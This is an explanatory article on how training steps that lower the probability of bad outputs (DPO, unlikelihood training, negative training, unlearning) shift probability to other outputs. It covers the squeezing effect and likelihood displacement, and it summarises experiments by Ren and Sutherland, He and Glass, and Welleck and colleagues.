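# Side effects of training language models to avoid bad outputs

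## Background: lowering the probability of an output

In language model training, a negative update is a step that lowers the probability of a chosen output, usually one marked as bad. Such steps can have unexpected effects. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single yes-or-no question, favouring the answer "No" over "Never". Within a few steps, one of the models became much more likely to answer "Yes", even though "Yes" was not in the training pair and the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, was falling as it should.

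Negative updates can make good outputs less likely, shift probability to worse outputs, or weaken abilities that the training didn't target, but often they do no harm. Telling these cases apart requires a few mostly simple concepts.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from all the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the unembedding, which is the same whatever the text. The inner product of the two is the token's raw score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one:

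p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering only the middle logit, from 1 to 0, changes the probabilities to roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The other two probabilities rise by the same proportion, 18%, because the sum in the softmax denominator shrinks. This proportional increase is about the mildest side effect possible. A real training step also moves the other logits, because it changes parameters on which all the logits depend.

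The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products get very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −139. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response.

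### Why lowering differs from raising

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses by raising their log-probability. Its loss, −log p(y | x), reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the example a probability of one. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that the update to the logits at each token points from the model's current distribution towards the distribution that puts all the probability on the example's token. The update gets smaller as the model approaches that distribution.

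A negative update flips the sign of the loss, which becomes log p(y | x) and has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of a bad output from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ lowers the loss by the same amount, though nobody sampling from the model would notice the difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, describe the basic negative objective as "unbounded below", with no learning target. A model that answers "No", one that answers "Yes" and one that emits random characters can all give the bad output "Never" the same near-zero probability, in which case all three have the same loss.

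The loss doesn't specify which outputs should gain the probability that the penalized output loses. That depends on which outputs the model already assigned high probability and on how its internal vectors are arranged. Researchers still disagree about what negative updates contribute over a whole training run. Wang and colleagues list three interpretations in the literature: negative updates make the model forget, restrain the rest of the training, or steer the model towards an implicit target of their own.

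### Four uses of negative updates

Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training for text generation in 2019. It lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, such as needless repetitions, and usually runs alongside ordinary training on good text.

Preference training uses comparisons between two responses. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse response. Developers have used DPO or a variant of it on Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3, among other models (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

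Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data, such as private, harmful or copyrighted text, from a trained model. The most direct method, gradient ascent, minimizes the log-probability of the unwanted text, but it can make the model produce gibberish.

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model has just produced. A response that scores below a baseline gets a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, the baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

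Only some of these methods use negative updates alone. DPO and reinforcement learning raise the probability of some outputs while lowering the probability of others, and the two effects can partly cancel or reinforce each other. An analysis of negative updates alone therefore doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Preference pairs, the reference model and KL divergence

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which is better. The better response is called the preferred output and the other the dispreferred output. Human annotators can supply the labels, though Lambert notes that in most popular datasets a strong model now does the judging. The label is only comparative, so it would look the same if both responses were excellent or both were poor.

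DPO measures progress against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, typically the result of SFT. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.20 and the dispreferred output 0.10, and training lowers these to 0.10 and 0.01. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 10, so the training has worked by DPO's measure. But the preferred output is half as likely as it was, and the pair's combined probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.11. The other 0.19 has moved to responses outside the pair, about which the preference label contains no information. The formal treatment in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows both responses to lose probability while the ratio between them increases.

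To measure how far a whole distribution has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over responses it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

summed over every response y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters. If a reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model splits it 0.9 to 0.1, then D(trained ‖ reference) is about 0.37 and D(reference ‖ trained) about 0.51.

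The two orders of the KL divergence also penalize different things. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty on D(trained ‖ reference), which, as Lambert explains, grows large when the trained model assigns substantial probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference. The reverse, D(reference ‖ trained), grows large when the trained model assigns very little probability to text that is likely under the reference. The SFT loss is, up to a constant, this second divergence with the training data's distribution in place of the reference.

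### Constructed and sampled bad outputs

A bad output is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from somewhere else ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model). Constructed bad outputs, which people write themselves, make by editing good answers, or generate with another model, are off-policy.

An output's initial probability depends on its source. A response sampled from the model is one the model produces with reasonable probability, but according to Ren and Sutherland, the model probably already assigns low probability to responses from people or other models. This applies to both preferred and dispreferred outputs. If other responses are far more likely, reinforcement learning on fresh samples will practically never push down a response with a probability of 10⁻⁶¹, because it will practically never draw that response. Training on a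 fixed dataset that contains the response can push it down on every pass.

The line between on-policy and off-policy data is blurry in practice, because developers often sample responses once, before training, and call the dataset on-policy even though the model changes with every step. Current recipes also differ in where their responses come from. According to Lambert, the data for Tülu 3 mixed completions from the model in training with those of other models, on the theory that training should act on text the model would produce. The later Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took their preferred responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and their dispreferred ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. Both approaches have produced usable models, which is some reason to doubt that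 off-policy data is always harmful.

### Three kinds of damage, and how to measure them

A drop in the probability of preferred outputs is the easiest damage to detect. Researchers compute the log-probability of each preferred output before and after training, then average the change over the dataset. When the average falls even though the preference loss has improved, Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement. The measurement takes little compute because it needs no new text from the model and no judge, but it covers only the responses in the dataset.

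**Other outputs to the same prompt get worse.** To detect this, researchers examine what the model now produces. For one-token answers, they can list the tokens whose probability rose most. For longer answers, they sample responses and have people or another model grade them. If the training was meant to make a model decline dangerous requests, the natural measure is the refusal rate, the share of sampled responses that a judge classifies as refusals. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) measured general quality with a win probability. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answer and a competitor's answer to each of 433 prompts, and a formula turned the difference in scores into a probability of winning. The paper also measured diversity by how widely probability was spread over the ten most likely next tokens.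 Both measures are needed because a model can keep its win rate for a while as its answers grow more alike. Any measure that relies on a judge, whether a person or a model, is also subject to that judge's errors.

**Behaviour on unrelated prompts gets worse.** Since every prompt passes through the same parameters, an update on one can change the answers to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives this effect for negative updates, showing that a badly placed one can alter the model's confidence on examples that were not in the training step. Researchers check for this with tests unrelated to the training data. Shi and colleagues used two sets of factual questions totalling about 11,600 items. In unlearning, the usual check is a retain set, which is data on which the model's behaviour should not change.

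Damage to unrelated behaviour is also the hardest to attribute to negative updates, because ordinary fine-tuning causes it too. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) used SFT, with no negative term, to teach a model to navigate streets by compass directions, then tested it with left and right instead. The model got 80.8% of steps right on that test before training and 1.3% after. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the figure from 80.8% to 91.8%. The test was a variant of the trained task, so its prompts weren't entirely unrelated, but the result shows why a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that negative updates caused the damage. A convincing experiment needs a matched run with the negative part removed or reduced.

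### Why a fall in log-probability need not be a fall in quality

Most questions have many good answers, so lowering the probability of one of them can be harmless. For example, if a model shifts probability from "No" to the same word with a leading space, the log-probability of "No" drops, but the answer is just as good for the reader. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

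The probability of a long response can also fall sharply when the probability of each token barely changes. A drop of 1 in the log-probability of a 200-token response cuts the response's probability by 63%. If the drop is spread evenly over the tokens, the probability of each token falls by about 0.5%.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity that follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. Draw responses from the reference model, and average the change in their log-probability between the reference and the trained model:

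average of [log p_trained(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)] = −D(reference ‖ trained)

The right-hand side is never positive, so whenever training changes the model's distribution, the reference model's own outputs lose log-probability on average. In the earlier example with two answers, the average change is −0.51, even if the answer that rose to 0.9 is the correct one.

Developers commonly run SFT on the preferred outputs before DPO. The reference model then produces similar text, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the preferred outputs should lose probability on average during DPO, though any single one may still gain it. This conclusion is exact only if SFT has fully matched the distribution of preferred outputs, which a short run won't do.

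A higher log-probability isn't reliably better either. In experiments with two Cohere models, Shi and colleagues found that models with a higher likelihood of the preferred outputs recalled facts better. Models with a slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied output and perform better on new prompts, but a likelihood that was too low was harmful.

A fall in probability can still be harmful. The identity holds both for a model that has improved and for one that now answers in gibberish, and the average change could be −0.51 in either case. Telling the two apart requires finding which outputs became more probable.

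## Where the probability goes after one negative update

The simplest case is one prompt, one token to predict, and one training step that lowers the log-probability of a bad token, y⁻. The softmax alone determines much of how the other tokens' probabilities change.

### One step on five tokens

The log-probability of the bad token is its own logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

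log p(y⁻) = z(y⁻) − log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

Raising another token's logit slightly enlarges the denominator, so log p(y⁻) falls by the size of the change times that token's current probability. Raising the bad token's own logit affects both terms, and log p(y⁻) rises by the size of the change times 1 − p(y⁻). A gradient step moves each logit in proportion to its effect. With step size s, the changes are:

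- the bad token's logit falls by s × (1 − p(y⁻));
- every other token's logit rises by s × that token's own probability.

The second change causes the side effects because it favours tokens that are already likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an intuition for why it does. A token becomes less probable when the softmax denominator grows, and raising the largest logit is the most efficient way to increase the denominator.

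Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and s = 1. The outcome depends heavily on which token the step penalizes.

| Token | Before | After penalizing E | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalizing E makes it less likely, but B, C and D also each lose a third or more of their probability, even though the training step didn't penalize them. Token A gains 0.11. E had only 0.01 to begin with, so nearly all of that gain comes from B, C and D. Penalizing A instead makes all four other tokens more likely.

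The pattern doesn't depend on the large step of s = 1. With s = 0.1, penalizing E raises A to 0.713 and lowers B, C and D to 0.145, 0.096 and 0.038.

For small steps there is a simple test for which tokens gain. A token j other than the bad one becomes more likely exactly when

p(j) + p(y⁻) > p(1)² + p(2)² + …

where the sum on the right covers every token. That sum measures how peaked the distribution is. It equals 1 when one token has all the probability, and 1/V when V tokens share it equally. In the example it is 0.524. If the step penalizes E, another token needs a probability above 0.514 to gain, and only A has that. If the step penalizes A, every other token passes the test. The same holds whenever the bad token is the most likely one, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability.

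Penalizing a bad token can lower the probability of other tokens even when the bad token is fairly likely. B is the second most likely token, but penalizing it raises only A's probability, because only A is above the resulting threshold of 0.374. C, D and E all lose probability.

The size of the update also depends on whether the loss lowers the bad token's probability or its logarithm. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, derives the logit changes for a step that lowers the probability itself. The other logits still rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, but every change is multiplied by p(y⁻), the bad token's probability. A step against a token with probability 0.01 is therefore a hundred times smaller than it would be with a loss on the log-probability. The log-probability loss lacks this factor, and it pushes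 the bad token's logit down hardest when the token is already very unlikely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. Their proofs are for multiclass logistic regression, where each input's hidden embedding is fixed and training changes only the unembeddings. In that model the logit changes above are exact, and s is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden embedding. A higher learning rate or a longer embedding therefore strengthens all the effects described below.

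Two results hold for any starting distribution and any step size:

- The bad token loses probability. Its logit falls while all the others rise, so its share has to shrink.
- The most likely token other than the bad one gains probability. No other logit rises by more, and the bad token's logit falls, so its share has to grow.

What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. Ren and Sutherland also prove that they gain equally if all tokens start out equally likely. For other distributions, the paper describes three trends. Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose. A more peaked distribution strengthens this effect, until in the extreme only the top token gains. The less likely the bad token already is, the more the others lose. The small-step test explains the last two trends, since a more peaked distribution and a lower p(y⁻) both raise the threshold.

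Ren and Sutherland illustrated these trends with a toy model of 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, a negative step on one of them spread the lost probability evenly over the rest. They then made classes 5 to 11 likely and penalized the most likely one, class 11. The probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes barely changed. From the same starting point, they instead penalized class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001. Class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. This third case has the worst ratio of benefit to harm, because making class 42 rarer could hardly change what the model produced, while the side effect changed the whole distribution.

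None of this is proven for language models, because training them changes the hidden embeddings as well as the unembeddings, their responses consist of many tokens, and most methods combine negative updates with positive ones.

### Why repeated steps make it worse

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the same effect through curvature. They keep the logistic-regression setting but follow all tokens at once, whereas Ren and Sutherland's guarantees cover only two.

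Their analysis concerns the residual, which is the model's probabilities minus a distribution that puts everything on the labelled token. In ordinary training the labelled token is the right answer and the residual is the error that remains. In a negative update the label is the bad token, and training pushes the model away from it. Luo and colleagues split the residual into independent directions, each with its own curvature λ. Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the logits move in that direction. After one small step, the part of the residual in each direction is approximately

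- (1 − sλ) times its old size in a positive update;
- (1 + sλ) times its old size in a negative update.

The error in the approximation is of order s². A positive update thus shrinks the residual, which makes the next step on the logits smaller, while a negative update increases the residual and makes the next step larger. In both cases, the residual changes fastest where curvature is high.

With only two tokens, of probabilities p and 1 − p, there is one direction, and its curvature is 2p(1 − p). The curvature is 0.5 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Repeated negative steps therefore move probability fastest when more than one token is likely, because curvature is high there.

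The residual's squared length is (1 − p(y⁻))² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the other tokens. Once the bad token's probability is close to zero, the first term is close to its maximum of 1, so the residual can grow much further only if the remaining probability gathers on fewer tokens.

Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with three classes. They trained it on class 0 for ten epochs, to imitate SFT, and then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. The probability of class 2 also fell, and only that of class 0 rose. Their account describes how fast the squeezing proceeds, and they use it to motivate a remedy, sharpness-aware training. It doesn't independently support the claim that squeezing happens in language models, because it relies on the same fixed embeddings.

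### How an update reaches other responses and prompts

So far the token being penalized and the tokens being observed have shared a single context. To connect different contexts, Ren and Sutherland break a training step into three factors. If the model trains on prompt xᵤ with label yᵤ, the change in its log-probabilities for another prompt xₒ is approximately

Δ log p(· | xₒ) ≈ −η × A(xₒ) × K(xₒ, xᵤ) × G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

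where η is the learning rate. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

**G, the residual factor,** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. For SFT it is the residual just described, and for a negative update its sign flips.

**K, the similarity kernel,** also called the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how much an update on one prompt changes the logits on the other. It is the product of two gradients, which measure how the logits on xₒ and xᵤ respond to each parameter in the network. K is large when the logits on the two prompts depend on the parameters in similar ways.

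**A, the softmax factor,** converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for xₒ, from each logit's change. This subtraction is why B could lose probability in the five-token example even though its logit rose.

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrate the formula on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 made the network more confident in the label "4" for other images of a 4, somewhat more confident in it for similar-looking images of other digits, and hardly more confident in it for images that look different. Over a whole training run, the network came to assign a noticeable probability to the label "9" for images of a 4.

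For language models, the "input" in the formula is the prompt plus the response tokens before the one being predicted, and the total effect is a sum over the tokens of the training response. Through the kernel, an update on one response can therefore affect other responses, whether to the same prompt or a different one. If the update is negative, the squeezing spreads too. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the effect on another context depends on how severe the squeezing was at the source, how similar the two contexts are to the model, and how confident the model already is in the second one.

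People can't always tell which texts a model will treat as similar. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on responses that ChatGPT had rephrased, the update changed the probability of other ChatGPT-written text more than that of the original responses. They suggest that text from one model shares favoured idioms or phrases.

The decomposition is exact only for a very small step. To extend it over a training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly on the digit network, where the ranking of influences settled after the early epochs. Calculating the kernel for a language model takes too much compute, so they instead estimated a lower bound from observed changes in probability. That bound was reasonably stable, so the assumption is plausible for short fine-tuning runs but not established.

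### When a positive update cancels the squeezing

DPO raises one response while it lowers another. In the simplest case, where both responses are single tokens, this can remove the squeezing entirely. Suppose the step raises B and lowers E with equal strength. Lowering E raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, and raising B lowers the logits of all tokens except B and E by the same amounts. These changes cancel, so the step only raises B's logit by s and lowers E's by s. With s = 1, the five probabilities become about 0.56, 0.33, 0.080, 0.032 and 0.003. Token A's probability now falls, whereas it rose to 0.81 when the step only penalized E.

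The cancellation requires a shared context. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the dispreferred one begins "I don't believe", the context is the same in both until the second word has been chosen. After that, the contexts differ, so the two pushes act on different logits and cancel only to the extent that the kernel links them. In long responses, most tokens come after the responses diverge.

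*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests this argument on a very small model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model had a 16-token vocabulary and fixed embeddings, and its training sequences were random, so the "good" ones were no better than the "bad" ones. Training on good sequences alone made the model's distributions flatter. Adding bad sequences of the same length, with equal and opposite strength, made them more peaked. According to the thesis, this happens because positive updates raise many different tokens, one at a time, while negative updates keep adding probability to whichever token is already most likely.

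The two runs differed only in the negative part, which makes this a useful control. It shows that pairing doesn't always prevent squeezing, even when the two sides have equal strength. We can't infer from it how much squeezing remains in a full-sized model, where the preferred and dispreferred responses have more in common than random sequences do.

### Tracking the probability in language models

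Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in real models. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training data was 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. From the 5,000 prompts they picked 500 to probe, and measured how likely the model found various responses to them as training went on. Besides the preferred and dispreferred responses, these included:

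- rephrasings of both, some keeping the meaning and some keeping only the format;
- good answers to other prompts;
- unrelated English sentences;
- the words of a response in random order.

During SFT, the preferred response steadily gained probability. Its rephrasings gained at first and later declined, while shuffled words declined throughout. This fits the decomposition, in which similar text also gains probability while the upward push is strong, and everything else loses probability to the trained response.

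During DPO, nearly all the tracked responses lost probability, including the preferred ones, which rose at first in some runs. The differences in how fast they fell were again consistent with the kernel account. The dispreferred response fell faster than its rephrasings, and the preferred response fell more slowly than its rephrasings. Rephrasings of the dispreferred response also fell faster than those of the preferred one, although neither kind was in the training data. The shuffled words resemble neither response, yet they fell much faster than they had during SFT at the same learning rate, which similarity to the dispreferred response can't easily explain.

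Since probabilities sum to one, other tokens had to gain probability. Ren and Sutherland found that the model's most likely tokens did. At each position in the preferred response, they took the token with the highest probability given the prompt and the response's preceding words, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the preferred response had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT. If the responses were 100 tokens long, the top token's typical probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53 during DPO.

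Ren and Sutherland call this the greedy choice, but each token follows the dataset's response up to that point, not the previous greedy tokens. The resulting sequence isn't a text the model would write, and it may not even be grammatical. They also picked the most likely token again at every measurement, so the rise shows that the distributions became more peaked, as the squeezing effect predicts, but not that the tokens that were most likely before training gained probability.

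Two further comparisons support the squeezing explanation. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO, and responses lost probability faster during DPO after longer SFT. The theory predicts this because longer SFT makes the model's distribution more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely. Both changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In another comparison, they also trained the model on the dispreferred responses before DPO, making those responses more likely at the start. The most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly during DPO.

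The thesis also reports results on randomly shuffled text, which is unlike the training data. During DPO, the log-probability of the top tokens at each position rose there too, so the sharpening wasn't confined to the responses in the preference pairs.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, later found the same directions of change when they trained Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35, while the top choices gained 5.85. They also reproduced the pattern in logistic regression. Their gain for the top choices was much smaller than the gain of 50 that Ren and Sutherland found, so the direction of the effect looks more dependable than its size. In both experiments, these measurements came from fixed datasets and models with under three billion parameters.

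### From peaked distributions to repetitive text

The squeezing effect favours the tokens that were already most likely, whether or not they form a good answer, so a more peaked distribution can do harm. Ren and Sutherland propose that this contributes to a familiar failure in which a model repeats the same phrase over and over. As probability concentrates on a few common tokens, sampling is less likely to break out of a loop. Holtzman and colleagues had already linked peaked distributions to repetition in 2020.

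The thesis gives two examples of output from models trained with DPO. In one, the model repeatedly thanks the user and wishes them a good day. In the other, a reply about calf exercises turns into a long series of questions beginning "What if it makes you", many of them repeated.

These examples fit the explanation but don't establish it, and Ren and Sutherland offer it as a reasonable hypothesis. In support, they found that such loops were less common in the model first trained on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, whose top tokens gained probability more slowly. They don't give counts. When they compared their models' quality on 1,000 test prompts, they left out the repetitive responses and still had nearly 1,000 comparisons, so the loops were probably rare in those runs.

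## Unlikelihood and negative training in text generation

One of the earliest uses of negative updates in text generation was to stop repetition, though they may also make text more repetitive. Two methods from 2019 lower the probability of unwanted text. Negative training lowers log p, where p is the probability of a whole sentence that a dialogue model should never produce. Unlikelihood training minimizes −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a single unwanted token. The two losses push the model at very different strengths, which affects the problems they fix and the side effects they cause.

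### Negative training against malicious replies

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) worked with small recurrent networks that reply to a line of dialogue. Certain inputs made these networks assign surprisingly high probability to insults and threats. For example, they assigned such a probability to "no one will help you" as a reply to a harmless line about waiting a minute.

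The quantity to reduce is the probability that the model produces a bad reply. Its gradient is an average over replies sampled from the model, in which each bad reply contributes the gradient of its log-probability. Since a given malicious sentence would almost never turn up in such a sample, the algorithm works from a handwritten list instead:

1. Take a malicious sentence and search for a trigger, an input that makes the sentence as likely as possible. The search changes one input word at a time and keeps the changes that help.
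2. Check whether the sentence is a hit. For two of the three datasets, a hit means that every word has a log-probability above the model's average for real dialogue.
3. If it is a hit, take one step to lower the sentence's log-probability and one to raise that of an ordinary reply from the training data. Then repeat the check.
4. Once it is no longer a hit, move on to the next sentence. Go through the list 20 times, searching for new triggers each time.

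The loss for each pair of steps is

log p(bad sentence | trigger) − λ × log p(ordinary reply | its own prompt)

where λ, set to 0.1 or 1, is the weight of the ordinary training. The first term has no lower bound, but the check limits it in practice. On Ubuntu technical-support chats, the updates stop once any word of the sentence has a probability below about 1.7%.

He and Glass trained on 500 malicious sentences, then on longer lists that included machine-made paraphrases. They tested on 500 other sentences and tracked perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word of held-out text, so a model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 60 equally likely words.

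| Malicious sentences in training | Ubuntu: hits, perplexity | Switchboard: hits, perplexity | OpenSubtitles: hits, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6%, 59.49 | 27.6%, 42.81 | 36.6%, 70.81 |
| 500 | 2%, 60.42 | 13.4%, 42.91 | 12.2%, 77.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.4%, 60.72 | 5%, 42.96 | 7%, 68.77 |
| 2,500 | 0%, 62.11 | 2.6%, 43.51 | 6%, 74.07 |

Hits on the unseen sentences fell sharply, although many of these sentences closely resembled the training ones. The criterion for a hit is also loose. On Ubuntu, a five-token sentence can count as a hit even if the model assigns it a probability of only about one in 700 million.

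The effect on perplexity is harder to judge. On OpenSubtitles, a collection of film dialogue, perplexity rose by 10% with a list of 500 sentences but fell below its starting value with 1,000. If negative updates really raised perplexity, the increase should not vanish when the list doubles, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs. The comparison also lacks a run with only the ordinary updates. The models changed little on normal inputs, where their ten best replies before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

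### How common words become unlikely

Almost every malicious sentence contains harmless words. In "i hate you", only "hate" is objectionable, but training to lower the sentence's log-probability lowers the probability of all three words. A word like "you" appears in many sentences on the list, so its probability is lowered repeatedly. He and Glass found that such words sometimes became unlikely in normal text too, especially when the weight on ordinary training was small. A plausible explanation is that the unembedding has one vector per word for all contexts, so repeated updates against that vector can add up.

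They tried to fix this by applying no negative gradient to the most frequent words ("you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do") or to the marker that ends a sentence. This reduced the damage, but nearly every word of a malicious sentence still lost probability, when ideally only the key words would.

The end marker caused problems in a second experiment, which aimed to reduce dull replies. The Switchboard model, trained on telephone conversations, gave the same reply to 37.4% of test inputs. He and Glass counted the replies the model generated during training and penalized any whose share exceeded a threshold. Since the end marker closes every reply, it appeared in every negative example, and the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, so He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal strength.

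With that correction and a 1% threshold, the most frequent reply on Switchboard fell to 9.8% of outputs, close to the 10.0% in the human replies. Perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32. Human raters compared 300 replies per dataset from before and after training. On Switchboard, they preferred the new model 36.4% of the time and the old one 18.3%, with ties for the rest. On OpenSubtitles, they preferred the new model 22.6% of the time and the old one 19.0%, a gap of about 11 replies that could be due to chance. The raters saw one reply at a time, so their votes measure quality rather than variety. When the threshold was too low, the replies became too long or ungrammatical, and some of the more varied replies were unrelated to the input.

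### Unlikelihood training against repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. Given the start of a sentence about the languages in a song, the model listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. The model used greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step.

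Their token-level loss has two parts. At each position in the training text, it is

−log p(correct next token) − α × [log(1 − p(c₁)) + log(1 − p(c₂)) + … ]

where α is a weight and the unwanted tokens c₁, c₂, … are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. This discourages repetition, and it also makes common words less likely, because they tend to have appeared already. For He and Glass that was damage, but for Welleck and colleagues it was partly the aim, since their model overused common words.

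The sequence-level version trains on the model's own output. The model receives 50 tokens of real text and greedily generates 100 more. Wherever the continuation repeats an earlier run of tokens, the loss penalizes the repeated tokens. Each of the 1,500 updates uses either this loss or the original training loss, chosen at random with equal probability.

Welleck and colleagues measured repetition as the share of four-word runs in a continuation that duplicate another run. They tested greedy decoding and beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and picks the best.

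| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Ordinary, then sequence-level | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |

The figure for human text is 0.006. The rise in perplexity seems to come from the token-level loss, because tuning the ordinary model with the sequence-level loss cut repetition by more than two thirds while perplexity fell slightly. The token-level loss penalizes thousands of tokens that the model wasn't about to repeat, whereas the sequence-level loss targets repetitions that occurred.

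Crowdworkers preferred the model with both kinds of training to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 comparisons, despite its higher perplexity. The advantage was less clear when the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens. Crowdworkers then favoured the unlikelihood-trained model by 47 to 33, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, although language researchers favoured it by 30 to 6. Human-written continuations beat the best model in 46 of 72 comparisons.

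In a further experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10% of the tokens the model generated, whether or not they were repeats. With greedy decoding, repetition on the validation data fell from 0.429 to 0.253, and perplexity improved slightly. Some of the benefit of unlikelihood training therefore comes from lowering the model's top choices in general, which flattens its predictions. When they penalized 90% of the tokens, the results depended on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, repetition barely changed, at 0.434, and the number of distinct words in the output halved. With beam search, repetition fell from 0.495 to 0.231 and the number of distinct words rose.

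### Comparing log p with log(1 − p)

Both losses lower the bad token's logit. A step that minimizes log p lowers it in proportion to 1 − p, as in the five-token example.

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). If the logit rises by a small amount δ, p rises by δ × p(1 − p) and 1 − p falls by the same amount. Dividing this amount by 1 − p gives the change in the loss, which is an increase of δ × p. A training step therefore lowers the logit in proportion to p.

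| Probability of the bad token | Push under log p | Push under −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Under either loss, the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, but every logit change under the unlikelihood loss is p / (1 − p) times the change under log p. Unlikelihood training therefore still causes the squeezing effect, but the effect is tiny when the bad token is already rare. In the earlier five-token example, penalizing token E at a probability of 0.01 raised token A's probability from 0.70 to 0.81. With the unlikelihood loss and the same step size, it rises only to 0.701.

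For small p, −log(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the unlikelihood loss is close to the probability of a bad output, which is what He and Glass originally set out to reduce. Their algorithm departs from that goal by penalizing listed sentences at full strength even when the model would rarely have sampled them.

### What the fading push leaves behind

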